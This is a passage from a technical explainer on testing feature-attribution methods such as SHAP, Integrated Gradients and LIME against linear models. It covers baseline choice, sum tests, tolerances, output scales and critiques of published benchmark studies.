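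Background data are a set of cases, usually real ones, used in place of a single baseline. Merrick and Taly (2019) show in *The Explanation Game* that the resulting Shapley attributions are the average of the attributions computed with each case as the baseline, provided the method fills in absent features without regard to the known ones. The choice of cases determines what the prediction is compared with. For example, Chen and colleagues mention explaining an older man's risk of death relative to that of other older men.

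On a linear model, all this averaging gives the same result as using the mean once. If rᵢ is feature i's value in a background case, the average of wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) over the cases is wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and the average of rᵢ. The starting values agree as well:

E[f(X)] = b + Σ wᵢE[Xᵢ] = f(E[X])

In the running example, take two background cases whose average is (1, 2, 0):

| Compared with | Output | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
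|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5, 1) | 16 | 6 | −12 | 0 | −6 |
| (2, −1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Average of the two | 9 | 4 | −3 | 0 | 1 |

The two cases give x₂ very different attributions, but their average is −3, the same as with the mean baseline. This holds even if the features are correlated, unless the method uses the known features to predict the absent ones.

The equality fails for nonlinear models. If f(x) = x² and the background consists of two cases, −1 and 1, their mean is 0, so f(E[X]) = 0. Both cases have an output of 1, so E[f(X)] = 1. The prediction at x = 2 is 4, so the attribution is 4 with the mean baseline and 3 with the background data. The difference of 1 is the variance of the background.

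For a linear test, only the mean of the background matters, but it has to be the mean of the rows the method actually used. Suppose x₂ has a standard deviation of 2 and the method draws 100 random rows. Their mean will typically differ from the full data's mean by about 2/√100 = 0.2. With a coefficient of 3, the attribution will then differ by about 0.6 from a reference value based on the full data, even if the method works perfectly.

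Chen and colleagues recommend using random rows when the background is large, and suggest k-means clustering, which groups similar rows, to cover the data better when it is small. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) cautions that the two approaches estimate different things, because a summary by clusters defines a different background distribution. On a linear model, the difference disappears if each cluster's average is weighted by the cluster's size, since the overall mean is then unchanged. Equal weights can change the mean a lot. If 90 rows have the value 0 and 10 rows have the value 10, the mean is 1, but the two cluster centres average 5. With a coefficient of 3, that moves the attribution by 12.

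### The blind spot

A feature that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of wᵢ × 0 = 0, however large its coefficient. Izzo and colleagues observe that an all-zeros baseline therefore gives every binary feature with the value 0 an attribution of 0. This correctly shows that the feature doesn't deviate from the baseline, but a reader could easily think the model ignores the feature. The baseline for the loan applicant is deliberately chosen to produce such zeros, and a lender could do the same to hide the effect of age.

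Features with common values have a milder version of the problem. Merrick and Taly describe a moving company whose model recommends hiring every man and no woman. It outputs 1 for men and 0 for women, so it is a linear model with a coefficient of 1. Since 90% of the applicants are men, a man's gender gets an attribution of only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 when the background is the applicant data. The attribution is 0.5 if the background has equal numbers of men and women, and 1 if the baseline is a woman. Someone checking this model for discrimination should probably use a woman as the baseline.

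A feature at its baseline value gets an attribution of 0, even if the model depends on it. In nonlinear models, averaging over background data instead of using the mean as the baseline can reduce this problem. For x² at x = 0, the mean baseline gives 0, while averaging over background values of −1 and 1 gives −1. In a linear model, both approaches give the same attribution, so a feature at the background's mean still gets 0. A tester should therefore choose inputs in which every feature differs from its baseline, because otherwise a method could get a coefficient badly wrong and still pass.

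### Experiments with different baselines

Haug and colleagues compared six kinds of baseline on five tabular datasets, using four attribution methods. They replaced the features that had the highest attributions with random noise and measured how far the model's classification score fell. They took a larger fall as a sign of better attributions.

All four methods were very sensitive to the baseline, and no baseline was best everywhere. Constant values, averages over training data, and blurred or noisy copies of the input generally did well. Random values from each feature's range and the case in the data furthest from the input often did not clearly beat a random baseline. Earlier work on images found random values from each feature's range competitive, so the ranking seems to depend on the kind of data.

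This is better evidence that the baseline matters than that any particular baseline is good. The noise that replaces the features is a kind of baseline too, and it may not match the one used to compute the attributions. Haug and colleagues also standardised the continuous features, so a constant of zero was the same as the mean for those features, which may partly explain why constants and averages did about equally well.

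### Neutral baselines

Some researchers look for a baseline at which the model's output is neutral. Izzo and colleagues propose the point where a decision changes. If a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 8, the baseline should score exactly 8. The attributions then add up to the applicant's score minus 8.

Many inputs may score 8, the threshold in this example, so choosing a baseline requires a rule. For a model with a single layer, the rule sets every feature with a positive coefficient to the same percentile p of its data, and every feature with a negative coefficient to percentile 100 − p. It then raises p until the output reaches the threshold. For the score 2x₁ − x₂, with both features spread evenly between 0 and 10, this happens at p = 60. The baseline is (6, 4), which scores 12 − 4 = 8.

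They tested an extension of this method to deeper networks on simulated data and on credit card records. The neutral baseline was the only one with which removing features steadily brought the classifier to complete uncertainty on both datasets. This is partly because the baseline is chosen to sit on the 50% threshold. When they retrained models after replacing the most important features with averages, the neutral baseline ranked first on the credit card records, but background data ranked first on the simulated data. The computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers, and they left regression to future work.

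*FRInGe* (2026) mentions a related proposal, in which "no information" means that the model's output has maximum entropy, meaning it is as uncertain as possible. For a two-class classifier, that is a probability of 50%, which is also the threshold Izzo and colleagues used in their experiments.

*A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) also covers regression. Its background consists of real cases whose predictions are close to the average prediction. One reason for this choice is that in a nonlinear model, the prediction at the mean input can differ from the average prediction. For f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, with independent features that have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the prediction at the mean input is 1, but the average prediction is 2. Another reason is that attributions vary with the random sample used as the background. On a classifier of handwritten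 digits, attributions based on different random samples of 100 images differed by about 10% of their typical size. Hentschel's method always selects the same background for a given dataset and model.

This selection can change the reference values even on a linear model. Take f = x₁ + x₂ and a dataset of three cases, (3, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 6). Their predictions are 3, 0 and 6, which average 3, so the only neutral case is (3, 0). The mean of the data is (1, 2). For the input (4, 4), the mean baseline gives attributions of (3, 2) and the neutral case gives (1, 4). Both sum to 5, so checking the total would not show which background the method used. Hentschel accepts that even backgrounds with the same average prediction can correspond to different questions.

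### What a test report should state

Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions should change with the baseline, and that this dependence is a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as canonical. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) likewise recommends reporting the baseline together with the attributions.

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for attribution studies, which they offer as a suggestion and not as an agreed standard. It covers the question, the method and the evidence. For a test on a linear model, these parts matter most:

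| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Output scale | Raw output, log-odds or probability | The model may be linear on only one scale |
| Baseline | The exact values, and whether they apply before or after standardising | The reference values depend on them |
| Background data | Which rows, how many, their weights, and the random seed | Their mean takes the place of the baseline |
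| Absent features | Whether they take baseline values, background values, or values predicted from the known features | The last option can change the reference values when features are correlated |

Coefficient times deviation applies only on an output scale where the model is linear, which is easy to overlook. Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, is linear in the log-odds but not in the probability. Suppose the log-odds are x₁ + x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). On the log-odds scale, each feature contributes 1. On the probability scale, changing one feature from its baseline value to its input value raises the output from 0.50 to 0.73, and then changing the other raises it to 0.88. The same change therefore adds 0.23 or 0.15, depending on the order.

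Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with a credit-risk model. The output is the probability of default, and the background is 1,000 samples from the training data. They report no sampling error because the method computes the Shapley values exactly. But if the 1,000 samples were drawn at random, a different draw would give somewhat different attributions, so the report should also identify the samples.

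The running example has no background data or random seed to report. It is enough to state that the attributions explain the model's raw output, that the baseline is (1, 2, 0) in the original units, and that absent features take their baseline values. Anyone with the model can then work out that the attributions should be (4, −3, 0).

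## Testing whether the attributions add up

The simplest test of an attribution method uses only the sum of the attributions. Completeness requires this sum to equal the prediction minus the baseline's prediction. Anyone who can run the model can check that without knowing its coefficients:

1. Run the model on the input and on the baseline, and subtract to get f(x) − f(x′).
2. Add up the attributions.
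3. Check that the two numbers differ by no more than a tolerance set in advance.

For local accuracy, SHAP's form of completeness, the tester adds the starting value to the attributions and compares the total with the prediction.

In the running example, the difference is 10 − 9 = 1.

| Attributions | Source | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −3, 0) | Reference values | 1 | Pass |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Equal split | 1 | Pass |
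| (−3, 4, 0) | Reference values with x₁ and x₂ swapped | 1 | Pass |
| (2, 3, 0) | Coefficients | 5 | Fail |
| (6, 3, 0) | Coefficient times value | 9 | Fail |

Coefficient times value fails only because its implicit baseline is all zeros, for which the correct sum is 10 − 1 = 9.

The test is necessary but weak, because it puts a single condition on three numbers. A program that swapped the first two columns would return (−3, 4, 0) and pass. Conditional attributions, which can give credit to x₃ when the features are correlated, pass too. The tester has to compare the individual values to catch swapped columns.

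Rescaling can also make almost any list of attributions pass this test. In February 2023, a user asked on PyTorch's forum, under the title *IG & KernelShap do not add up to prediction?*, why attributions from two methods did not sum to the model's output, although they could be rescaled to do so. Dividing the coefficients in the running example by 5 gives (0.4, 0.6, 0), which sums to 1 but still credits x₂ with raising the prediction. The user's attributions may not have needed rescaling, because they should sum to the output minus the baseline's output. In the running example, that difference is 1, while the output is 10.

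### Choosing a tolerance

Computers round numbers, so the test needs a tolerance. For Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues accept a sum within about 5% of the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. A copy of SHAP's test code on Snyk allows an error of one millionth, and the tests for the tree-model library XGBoost, in Debian's *test_shap.py*, are about as strict. Integrated Gradients needs a looser tolerance because it approximates an integral, while the tree methods in those tests calculate their values directly and should be off only by rounding.

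The result can depend on the tolerance. With a zero baseline and ε = 0.1, ε-LRP's attributions for the running example sum to 8.91 instead of 9, which passes with a tolerance of 5% but fails with a tolerance of one millionth.

A fixed tolerance can be too strict when outputs are large. Many machine learning programs store numbers in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. Near 1,000,000, neighbouring numbers are about 0.06 apart, so rounding alone could make a house-price model fail a tolerance of one millionth. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), in March 2025 the developers had to fix overly tight tolerances in the library's own check.

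A tolerance set as a percentage of f(x) − f(x′) can be too strict, because the difference can be zero. In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's example, contributions of 1 and −1 cancel, so a 5% tolerance allows no error. It is safer to scale the tolerance to the sum of the attributions' absolute values, which is 2 in that example and 7 in the running one.

### What a failure points to

When the attributions for a linear model don't add up, the cause is usually the wrong baseline, the wrong output scale, a bug or sampling error. The pattern of errors over many inputs helps distinguish these causes.

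If the method uses a baseline r and the tester uses x′, the sum is off by f(x′) − f(r), which is the same for every input. This is easy to do by accident because Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, uses zeros as the baseline in its version of Kernel SHAP if the user doesn't supply one. In the running example, every sum would then be too high by 9 − 1 = 8. Starting from the intercept, as in the formula Lundberg and Lee printed, also puts every total off by 8.

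A wrong output scale can come from any step between the linear formula and the final prediction. DataRobot's *SHAP reference* lists several such steps that a tester has to reproduce before comparing totals. For example, an insurer might multiply a predicted number of claims by the length of the policy, or cap very high predictions. If the running example's model capped its output at 8, the attributions and starting value would still total 10.

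According to SHAP's documentation, the attributions and predictions must cover the same cases in the same order. If the orders differ, the errors vary from case to case but cancel over the whole dataset, so checking only the average error would miss the mistake.

Sampling error changes with the random seed and shrinks as the sample grows. Lundberg and Lee describe an older way of estimating Shapley values that draws a separate sample for each feature. With 100 rows for each feature and standard deviations of 2, the attributions for x₁ and x₂ will typically be off by about 0.4 and 0.6. The two errors are independent, so the sum will typically be off by about 0.7. Using four times as many rows would halve this error.

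The sum test catches real bugs. In 2025, SHAP's developers fixed an integer overflow that made the check fail, and in May 2026 they corrected offsets in the totals for some XGBoost models with several classes. Both fixes concerned tree models, but a linear method could have similar faults. A wrong offset, like a wrong baseline, shifts every total by the same amount, so a constant error does not prove that the baseline is wrong.

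### Passes that carry no information

Sarpong and Commey point out that methods with completeness as an axiom pass the sum test trivially. Kernel SHAP, for example, fits a regression on a sample of feature subsets and constrains the attributions to have the correct sum. Lundberg and Lee's formula enforces this constraint by giving infinite weight to the empty and full subsets. Captum uses a weight of 1,000,000 instead, so its sums can be very slightly off on a nonlinear model.

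Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, note that two runs of the model are enough to satisfy the constraint, while an exact fit needs every other subset as well. They also derive a variant whose estimates are correct on average. Drop x₃ from the running example, leaving reference values of (4, −3), and let this variant sample just one subset:

| Subset sampled | Estimate | Sum |
|---|---|---|
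| x₁ alone | (13.5, −12.5) | 1 |
| x₂ alone | (−5.5, 6.5) | 1 |
| Average of the two estimates | (4, −3) | 1 |

Both estimates are badly wrong, and both pass with no error at all.

The original Kernel SHAP would get (4, −3) from either subset. If x₁ alone raises the output by 4 and the total must be 1, x₂ must get −3. With a fixed baseline, the effects in a linear model add up exactly, so the original version has no sampling error once it has enough subsets to separate the features' effects. A linear test therefore can't show how many samples a nonlinear model needs. Captum's default is 25 samples, and SHAP's is 2,048 plus two per feature.

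Another SHAP default could do more damage. Since version 0.47, Kernel SHAP has selected only the top ten features by default, and according to the documentation each row of attributions still has the right sum. If a linear model had 20 features that each contributed 1, ten of them would get zero, the other ten would share the total of 20, and the attributions would pass the sum test.

Integrated Gradients has a different blind spot. In practice, programs replace the integral with an average of the gradient at m points between the baseline and the input:

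(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

Testing on a linear model cannot check the numerical integration, because the gradient is constant and a single step already gives the exact result. With a zero baseline, that step is gradient times input, so a program that never integrated would also pass.

The function f(x) = x² does test it. Between 0 and 2, the output rises by 4:

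| Steps | Attribution | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 100% |
| 10 | 4.4 | 10% |
| 20 | 4.2 | 5% |
| 100 | 4.04 | 1% |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend running the sum test and adding steps if it fails. They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough, but used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. Attributions can pass the test and still be wrong, because errors can cancel. For x₁² − x₂² at the input (2, 2), one step gives (8, −8) instead of (4, −4), and both sum to the correct difference of 0.

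### Log-odds and probabilities

Logistic regression converts its log-odds z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). In the earlier example, where z = x₁ + x₂, the log-odds rise from 0 at the baseline to 2 at the input, and the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88. The attributions must therefore sum to 2 on the log-odds scale but to 0.38 on the probability scale, where each feature's Shapley value is 0.19.

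A tester who compares log-odds attributions with a change in probability will get a total of 2 instead of 0.38 and may blame a method that is working correctly. Adding the starting value to the attributions gives log-odds of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, which converts to the correct probability of 0.88. Converting each attribution separately doesn't work, because 0.73 + 0.73 is 1.46, and a probability can't exceed 1.

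This mistake is easy to make because SHAP's explainer for tree models defaults to log-odds attributions for an XGBoost classifier but probability attributions for a scikit-learn random forest. The explainer's built-in sum check currently runs only on the model's raw output.

The scale also affects how strict a tolerance is. In an example from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), removing one of two redundant clues lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The same drop in log-odds, from 0.85 to −0.85, would lower the probability from 0.70 to 0.30. So a tolerance of 0.05 in probability would allow an error of 1.7 in log-odds when the probability is close to 0 or 1, but not when it is near 0.5.

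With background data, the starting value depends on the scale on which the method averages. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of two equally likely log-odds, 0 and 4. Their average is 2. The corresponding probabilities, 0.50 and 0.98, average 0.74, which is 1.05 in log-odds.

SHAP's "logit" option averages probabilities and then reports attributions in log-odds, so its attributions can pass the sum test and still differ from the reference values. For example, if a model's log-odds equal x and the background values are 0 and 4, the reference attribution at x = 3 is 3 − 2 = 1, but the "logit" option gives 3 − 1.05 = 1.95. Each adds up to 3 with its own starting value, 2 for the reference and 1.05 for the "logit" option. The two agree when there is a single baseline, because there is nothing to average.

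A feature's attribution can be zero on one scale but not on the other. In the same model, an input of x = 2 is average, so its log-odds attribution is 0. Its predicted probability is 0.88 and the average is 0.74, so its probability attribution is 0.14. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) proves a similar result for two independent, normally distributed features. When the log-odds are above zero at the average input, both features get 0 there on the log-odds scale and a positive attribution on the probability scale. The paper also finds that the most important feature can differ between the scales, and *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) reports different rankings for a tree model.

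To test a method on logistic regression, it is best to give it the log-odds function as the model, without the "logit" option. The averages and the sum are then both on the log-odds scale, where the model is linear.

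## Comparing attributions with the reference, feature by feature

On a linear model, a tester can compare each attribution, and not only the sum, with its reference value, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). This takes only a few lines of code, but researchers have disagreed about what to compare with and how to measure agreement. Some of the failures they reported may be caused by the test rather than the attribution method.

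### How to run the comparison

1. Write down a linear model, or fit one to data.
2. Choose a baseline and several inputs, and calculate the reference values.
3. Run the method on the same model, with the same baseline and output scale.
4. If the method returns something other than contributions relative to the baseline, convert its output.
5. Subtract each reference value from its attribution, keeping the signs, and check the largest error against the tolerance.
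6. Compare rankings only after that.

Writing the model down lets the tester choose numbers that expose mistakes. The reference values should all differ in size, so that swapped columns show up. They should include positive and negative values, and a zero for a feature that the model ignores but whose value differs from its baseline. The running example, with reference values (4, −3, 0), meets these conditions.

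Fitting a model gives more realistic data, but then the reference values must come from the fitted coefficients. Suppose the data come from a model with a coefficient of 2, and the fitted coefficient is 1.9. For a deviation of 2, the correct attribution is 3.8, not 4, because the method explains the fitted model.

Step 4 is easy to forget. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) point out that LIME fits its regression to standardised features, so its coefficients are per standard deviation. Other methods need other conversions. Partial dependence fixes one feature at its actual value and averages the model's output over the data. Local permutation importance replaces one feature's value with values from other cases and averages the change in output. The table shows what each method would return for the running example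 if the data average is (1, 2, 0), every feature has a standard deviation of 2, and LIME's regression has no penalty.

| Method | Output | Conversion to (4, −3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 3, 0) | Multiply by the deviations, (2, −1, 2) |
| LIME on standardised features | (4, 6, 0) | Divide by the standard deviation, then multiply by the deviations |
| Partial dependence | (13, 6, 9) | Subtract the average prediction, 9 |
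| Local permutation importance | (−4, 3, 0) | Reverse the signs |

All four outputs contain the right information, and all four would fail a direct comparison.

### What similarity scores miss

Studies that cover many models usually reduce each comparison to a single score. Spearman's rank correlation replaces the numbers with their ranks, and is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Cosine similarity treats each list as an arrow and is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Researchers can calculate the rank correlation on the signed values or on their absolute sizes. These scores can disagree sharply:

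| Attributions | Fault | Largest error | Cosine | Rank correlation, signed | Rank correlation, sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −3, 0) | None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (8, −6, 0) | Everything doubled | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 3, 0) | A lost minus sign | 6 | 0.28 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (6, 3, 0) | Zero baseline | 6 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (2, 3, 0) | Coefficients only | 6 | −0.06 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The rank correlation of attribution sizes is perfect for three of the four faulty lists. One of these lists gives x₂ an attribution of +3, although x₂ lowered the prediction by 3.

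Rank correlation can also exaggerate small errors. If the reference values are (1.00, 1.01, 1.02) and the attributions are (1.02, 1.01, 1.00), no attribution is off by more than 0.02, but the rank correlation is −1. Tiny errors also lower the rank correlation when a model has many features that hardly matter, because they shuffle the order of those features.

Cosine similarity ignores overall scale, so it stays the same if a method doubles every attribution. Large attributions can also hide errors in small ones. With reference values of (100, 1, 1), a method that returned (100, −1, −1) would have a cosine similarity of 0.9996 despite getting two of the three signs wrong.

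Absolute error detects all of these faults, but it is in the units of the prediction. An error of 0.5 is trivial for a house price in dollars and large for log-odds. Averaging can also hide errors. If one attribution out of 1,000 is off by 10 and the rest are exact, the mean error is only 0.01. It is better to report the largest error alongside the size of the reference values.

Scores can be misread when some measure similarity and others measure distance. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, give an example meant to show that the measures can favour different explanations, but all three measures favour the same one. The reference is (0.32, 0.20, 0.42), and the two candidates are (0.21, 0.10, 0.32) and (0.21, 0.30, 0.12). The first candidate has the higher rank correlation (1 against −1), the higher cosine similarity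 (0.99 against 0.81) and the smaller straight-line distance from the reference. Rahnama and colleagues write that cosine similarity and distance favour the second. They may have made this mistake because the paper prints the distances under the heading of similarity, and a larger similarity is better while a larger distance is worse.

### A study of 40 datasets

Rahnama and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. They fitted linear regressions to 20 datasets and logistic regressions to another 20, then explained the test cases with LIME, Kernel SHAP and local permutation importance. For logistic regression they explained the log-odds, where the model is linear. They scored each explanation by the rank correlation between the sizes of its attributions and those of the reference, then averaged the scores over each dataset. They counted an average above about 0.7 as accurate.

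| Models | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 20 datasets | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression, 20 datasets | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |

They concluded that LIME and SHAP pass the test on linear regression, but that people cannot trust them for high-stakes classification. The numbers are now mainly of historical interest because library defaults have changed, but the study shows how much the results depend on the reference.

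Kernel SHAP's drop from 0.920 on linear regression to 0.212 on logistic regression is suspicious. Logistic regression is also linear on the log-odds scale, so the task is the same in both cases. The paper suggests that logistic regression may have a more complex decision boundary, or that a linear approximation may suit probabilities badly. Neither explanation fits, because the function the methods had to explain was linear.

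A score of 0.920 may not be a pass either, because Kernel SHAP is exact on a linear model when given enough samples, and so should score 1. According to RDocumentation's page for the R package kernelshap, its sampling methods also give the same results as the exact formula for additive models, provided the background is the full training data. The same study's average cosine similarity for SHAP on linear regression also suggests a problem. It was 0.075, which means the attributions were almost at right angles to the reference.

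### A reference without a baseline

The reference in this study is coefficient times value, wᵢxᵢ, with no baseline. Leaving out the baseline makes no difference for standardised numerical features, because their mean is zero. But the study codes categories as one-hot columns (one column per category, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the others), and these don't have a mean of zero.

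Suppose a column has a coefficient of 2, and 90% of cases have the value 1. The table compares the two references:

| Value | Coefficient times value | Coefficient times deviation from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 × (0 − 0.9) = −1.8 |

For a 0/1 feature that is usually 1, leaving out the baseline makes the common value look important and the rare one irrelevant. Using the mean as the baseline reverses this. If the model also has a numerical feature that contributes 1, the two references rank the features in opposite orders for a case where the 0/1 feature is 1. A method that returned exactly the mean-baseline attributions, (1, 0.2), would then have a rank correlation of −1 with the reference that has no baseline.

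The paper's worked example has the same problem. It fits a logistic regression to the logical function AND, which is true only if both inputs are 1, and gets a coefficient of 0.422 for each input. For the input (1, 0), the reference is (0.422, 0), which gives the second input no contribution. If the data are the four possible pairs of inputs, each input averages 0.5, and the attributions relative to the mean are (0.211, −0.211). The second input then lowers the log-odds, as expected, since AND is false because that input is 0.

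One-hot columns cause a further difficulty. Suppose three regions have coefficients of 0, 1 and 2. Adding 5 to each coefficient and subtracting 5 from the intercept leaves every real prediction unchanged, because each person lives in exactly one region. If the regions hold 50%, 30% and 20% of people, the values for someone in the third region are:

| Coefficients | Coefficient times value | Relative to the mean | Sum relative to the mean |
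|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 2) | (0, −0.3, 1.6) | 1.3 |
| (5, 6, 7) | (0, 0, 7) | (−2.5, −1.8, 5.6) | 1.3 |

Even with a baseline, the value for each region column depends on an arbitrary choice of coefficients. Only the sum of the three values, relative to the mean, is independent of that choice. A tester can still check each column against the coefficients of the model in hand, but someone who wants to know how much a person's region mattered should use the sum.

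### Does the missing baseline explain the low scores?

The published scores allow a rough check. Six of the 20 classification datasets have no categorical features. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, had tested the same 20 datasets in an earlier version of the study. Averaging the logistic regression scores separately for the two kinds of dataset gives:

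| Datasets | Version | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 with only numerical features | 2021 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 6 with only numerical features | 2023 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 14 with categorical features | 2021 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 14 with categorical features | 2023 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

In the 2023 version, nearly all of the failure comes from datasets with categorical features. A missing baseline would affect the scores most on these datasets, but it can't fully explain the failure, because both versions use the same reference and the scores still fell between versions. On the Titanic data, permutation importance went from 0.74 to −0.04, while its scores on the six numerical datasets didn't change. The most likely reason is a change in how the study processed the categorical columns, though the paper doesn't mention one.

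The 2021 version also contains a more direct test of the baseline. Rahnama and colleagues rescaled the data in three ways, which put the zero point of each numerical feature at its mean, its median or its minimum. Moving the zero point changes coefficient times value. It shouldn't change SHAP's attributions much, because they depend on the distance from the background. (They can change a little, since the researchers refitted the models each time, with a penalty on large coefficients.) For the six numerical datasets, the average scores are:

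| Zero point | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Median | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| Minimum | 0.55 | 0.20 |

SHAP does best when zero is the median, and permutation importance does best when zero is the mean. This is expected if SHAP's background was close to the median while permutation importance averaged over the data. That explanation is an inference, because the paper doesn't state which background SHAP used. The code is public, and rerunning it with a stated background and a matching reference could settle the question.

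Permutation importance on a linear model, as the paper defines it, equals −wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ), which is the reference value with its sign reversed. The study compares only sizes, so permutation importance and SHAP should get identical scores whenever they use the same data and SHAP has enough samples. But on one regression dataset with seven features, SHAP scored 1 and permutation importance scored 0.424. Sampling error can't account for the gap, because seven features have only 128 subsets and SHAP had 5,000 samples. Either the two methods used different data or the code differs from the formula.

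This undermines one of the paper's conclusions. Rahnama and colleagues took SHAP's lead on linear regression as evidence that methods benefit from being additive, meaning that their attributions sum to the prediction. But on a linear model, permutation importance is additive in the same sense as SHAP, apart from the sign, because its values sum to the average prediction minus the prediction.

### Coefficients as the target

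Other tests compare local attributions with the raw coefficients. Rahnama and colleagues report that OpenXAI, a benchmark Agarwal and colleagues released in 2022, does this for logistic regression. They found this in the benchmark's code, because its paper doesn't state it directly. In OpenXAI, gradient methods such as SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, matched the coefficients better than LIME and SHAP did.

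Using the coefficients as the target makes this result almost inevitable. The gradient of the log-odds is the list of coefficients. The gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p)wᵢ, which ranks the features in the same order, and averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input doesn't change that order. SHAP returns the coefficient times the deviation, so it should match the coefficients only by chance. A good score in this test shows that a method returns something proportional to the gradient, which is useful to know if the method is meant to do that.

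In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) criticise comparing attributions with a reference, using the example of a model with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3. They consider six common measures of agreement, based on whether two explanations share the same top features, signs or ranks. Their first objection is that the reference is the same for every input, although local explanations should be able to differ between inputs.

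Adding an input to their example shows how this penalises a correct method. With a zero baseline and the input (1, −5), the reference values are (0.7, −1.5). The second feature matters more and lowers the prediction. Compared with the coefficients, these values have the wrong order and one wrong sign:

| Explanation of the input (1, −5) | Ranks that match the coefficients | Signs that match the coefficients |
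|---|---|---|
| (0.7, −1.5), the reference values | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| (0.7, 0.3), the coefficients | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

A program that ignored the input and always printed the coefficients would get full marks.

Their second objection is that the scores barely depend on the model. Models with coefficients (0.99, 0.01), (0.99, 0.98) and (0.02, 0.01) all have two positive coefficients, the first larger, so any given explanation gets the same score for all three, even though the first coefficient is 99 times the second in the first model and almost equal to it in the second model.

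Rawal and colleagues conclude that evaluation should do without ground truth. They propose AXE, which measures how well the features with the highest attributions predict the model's output across the dataset. A measure like this may be necessary for models with no known answer. But neither objection counts against comparing attributions with the reference values on a linear model. The first is answered because the reference values change with the input. The second applies to measures that keep only ranks and signs, and this comparison uses the actual numbers. For an explanation of (0.7, 0.3), the largest error against (0.99, 0.01) is 0.29, and against (0.99, 0.98) it is 0.68. AXE also depends only on which features have the highest attributions, so its result would be the same if every attribution were twice as large as it should be.

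### Additive models

Carmichael and Scheirer apply the same idea to additive models and to models with terms that combine several features. Their reference is each term's value, with no baseline, and they convert the methods' outputs before comparing them. For SHAP, they add back each term's average. In the running example, the terms' averages are (2, 6, 0), so SHAP's (4, −3, 0) becomes (6, 3, 0), which equals coefficient times value.

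If a term combines several features, there is no single correct way to divide it among them. The researchers' algorithm, MatchEffects, therefore groups features that share a term and compares only the group totals. For a model such as x₁ + x₂x₃, it would check x₁ separately and x₂ and x₃ together. Larger groups make the test weaker, and if all the features end up in one group, only the sum test is left. For this reason, the researchers also report how closely the groups match the individual terms.

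Five methods were first tested on about 2,000 randomly generated formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features. Every method agreed less with the reference as the number of features and the complexity of the interactions grew, and SHAP did best overall. The methods also returned no explanation for many formulas. SHAP explained 91% of all the formulas and LIME only 39%. When there were many features, LIME explained mainly the simpler formulas, so its average score seemed to improve as features were added. Test reports should therefore state how many cases a method failed to explain, as well as its score on the rest.

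They then trained additive models and neural networks with an additive structure on real data. The table gives the average cosine distance from the reference, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so 0 is best:

| Data | Model | Partial dependence | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Additive model | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | Neural network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.001 |
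| COMPAS reoffending risk | Additive model | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS reoffending risk | Neural network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO home credit | Additive model | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO home credit | Neural network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits | Neural network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.049 |

SHAP's errors are close to zero on all the tabular data, including the two classification tasks, whereas it scored 0.212 in the 40-dataset study. This difference supports the view that the earlier reference was at fault. The settings also differed, because Carmichael and Scheirer turned off SHAP's feature selection, which would have removed far too many features.

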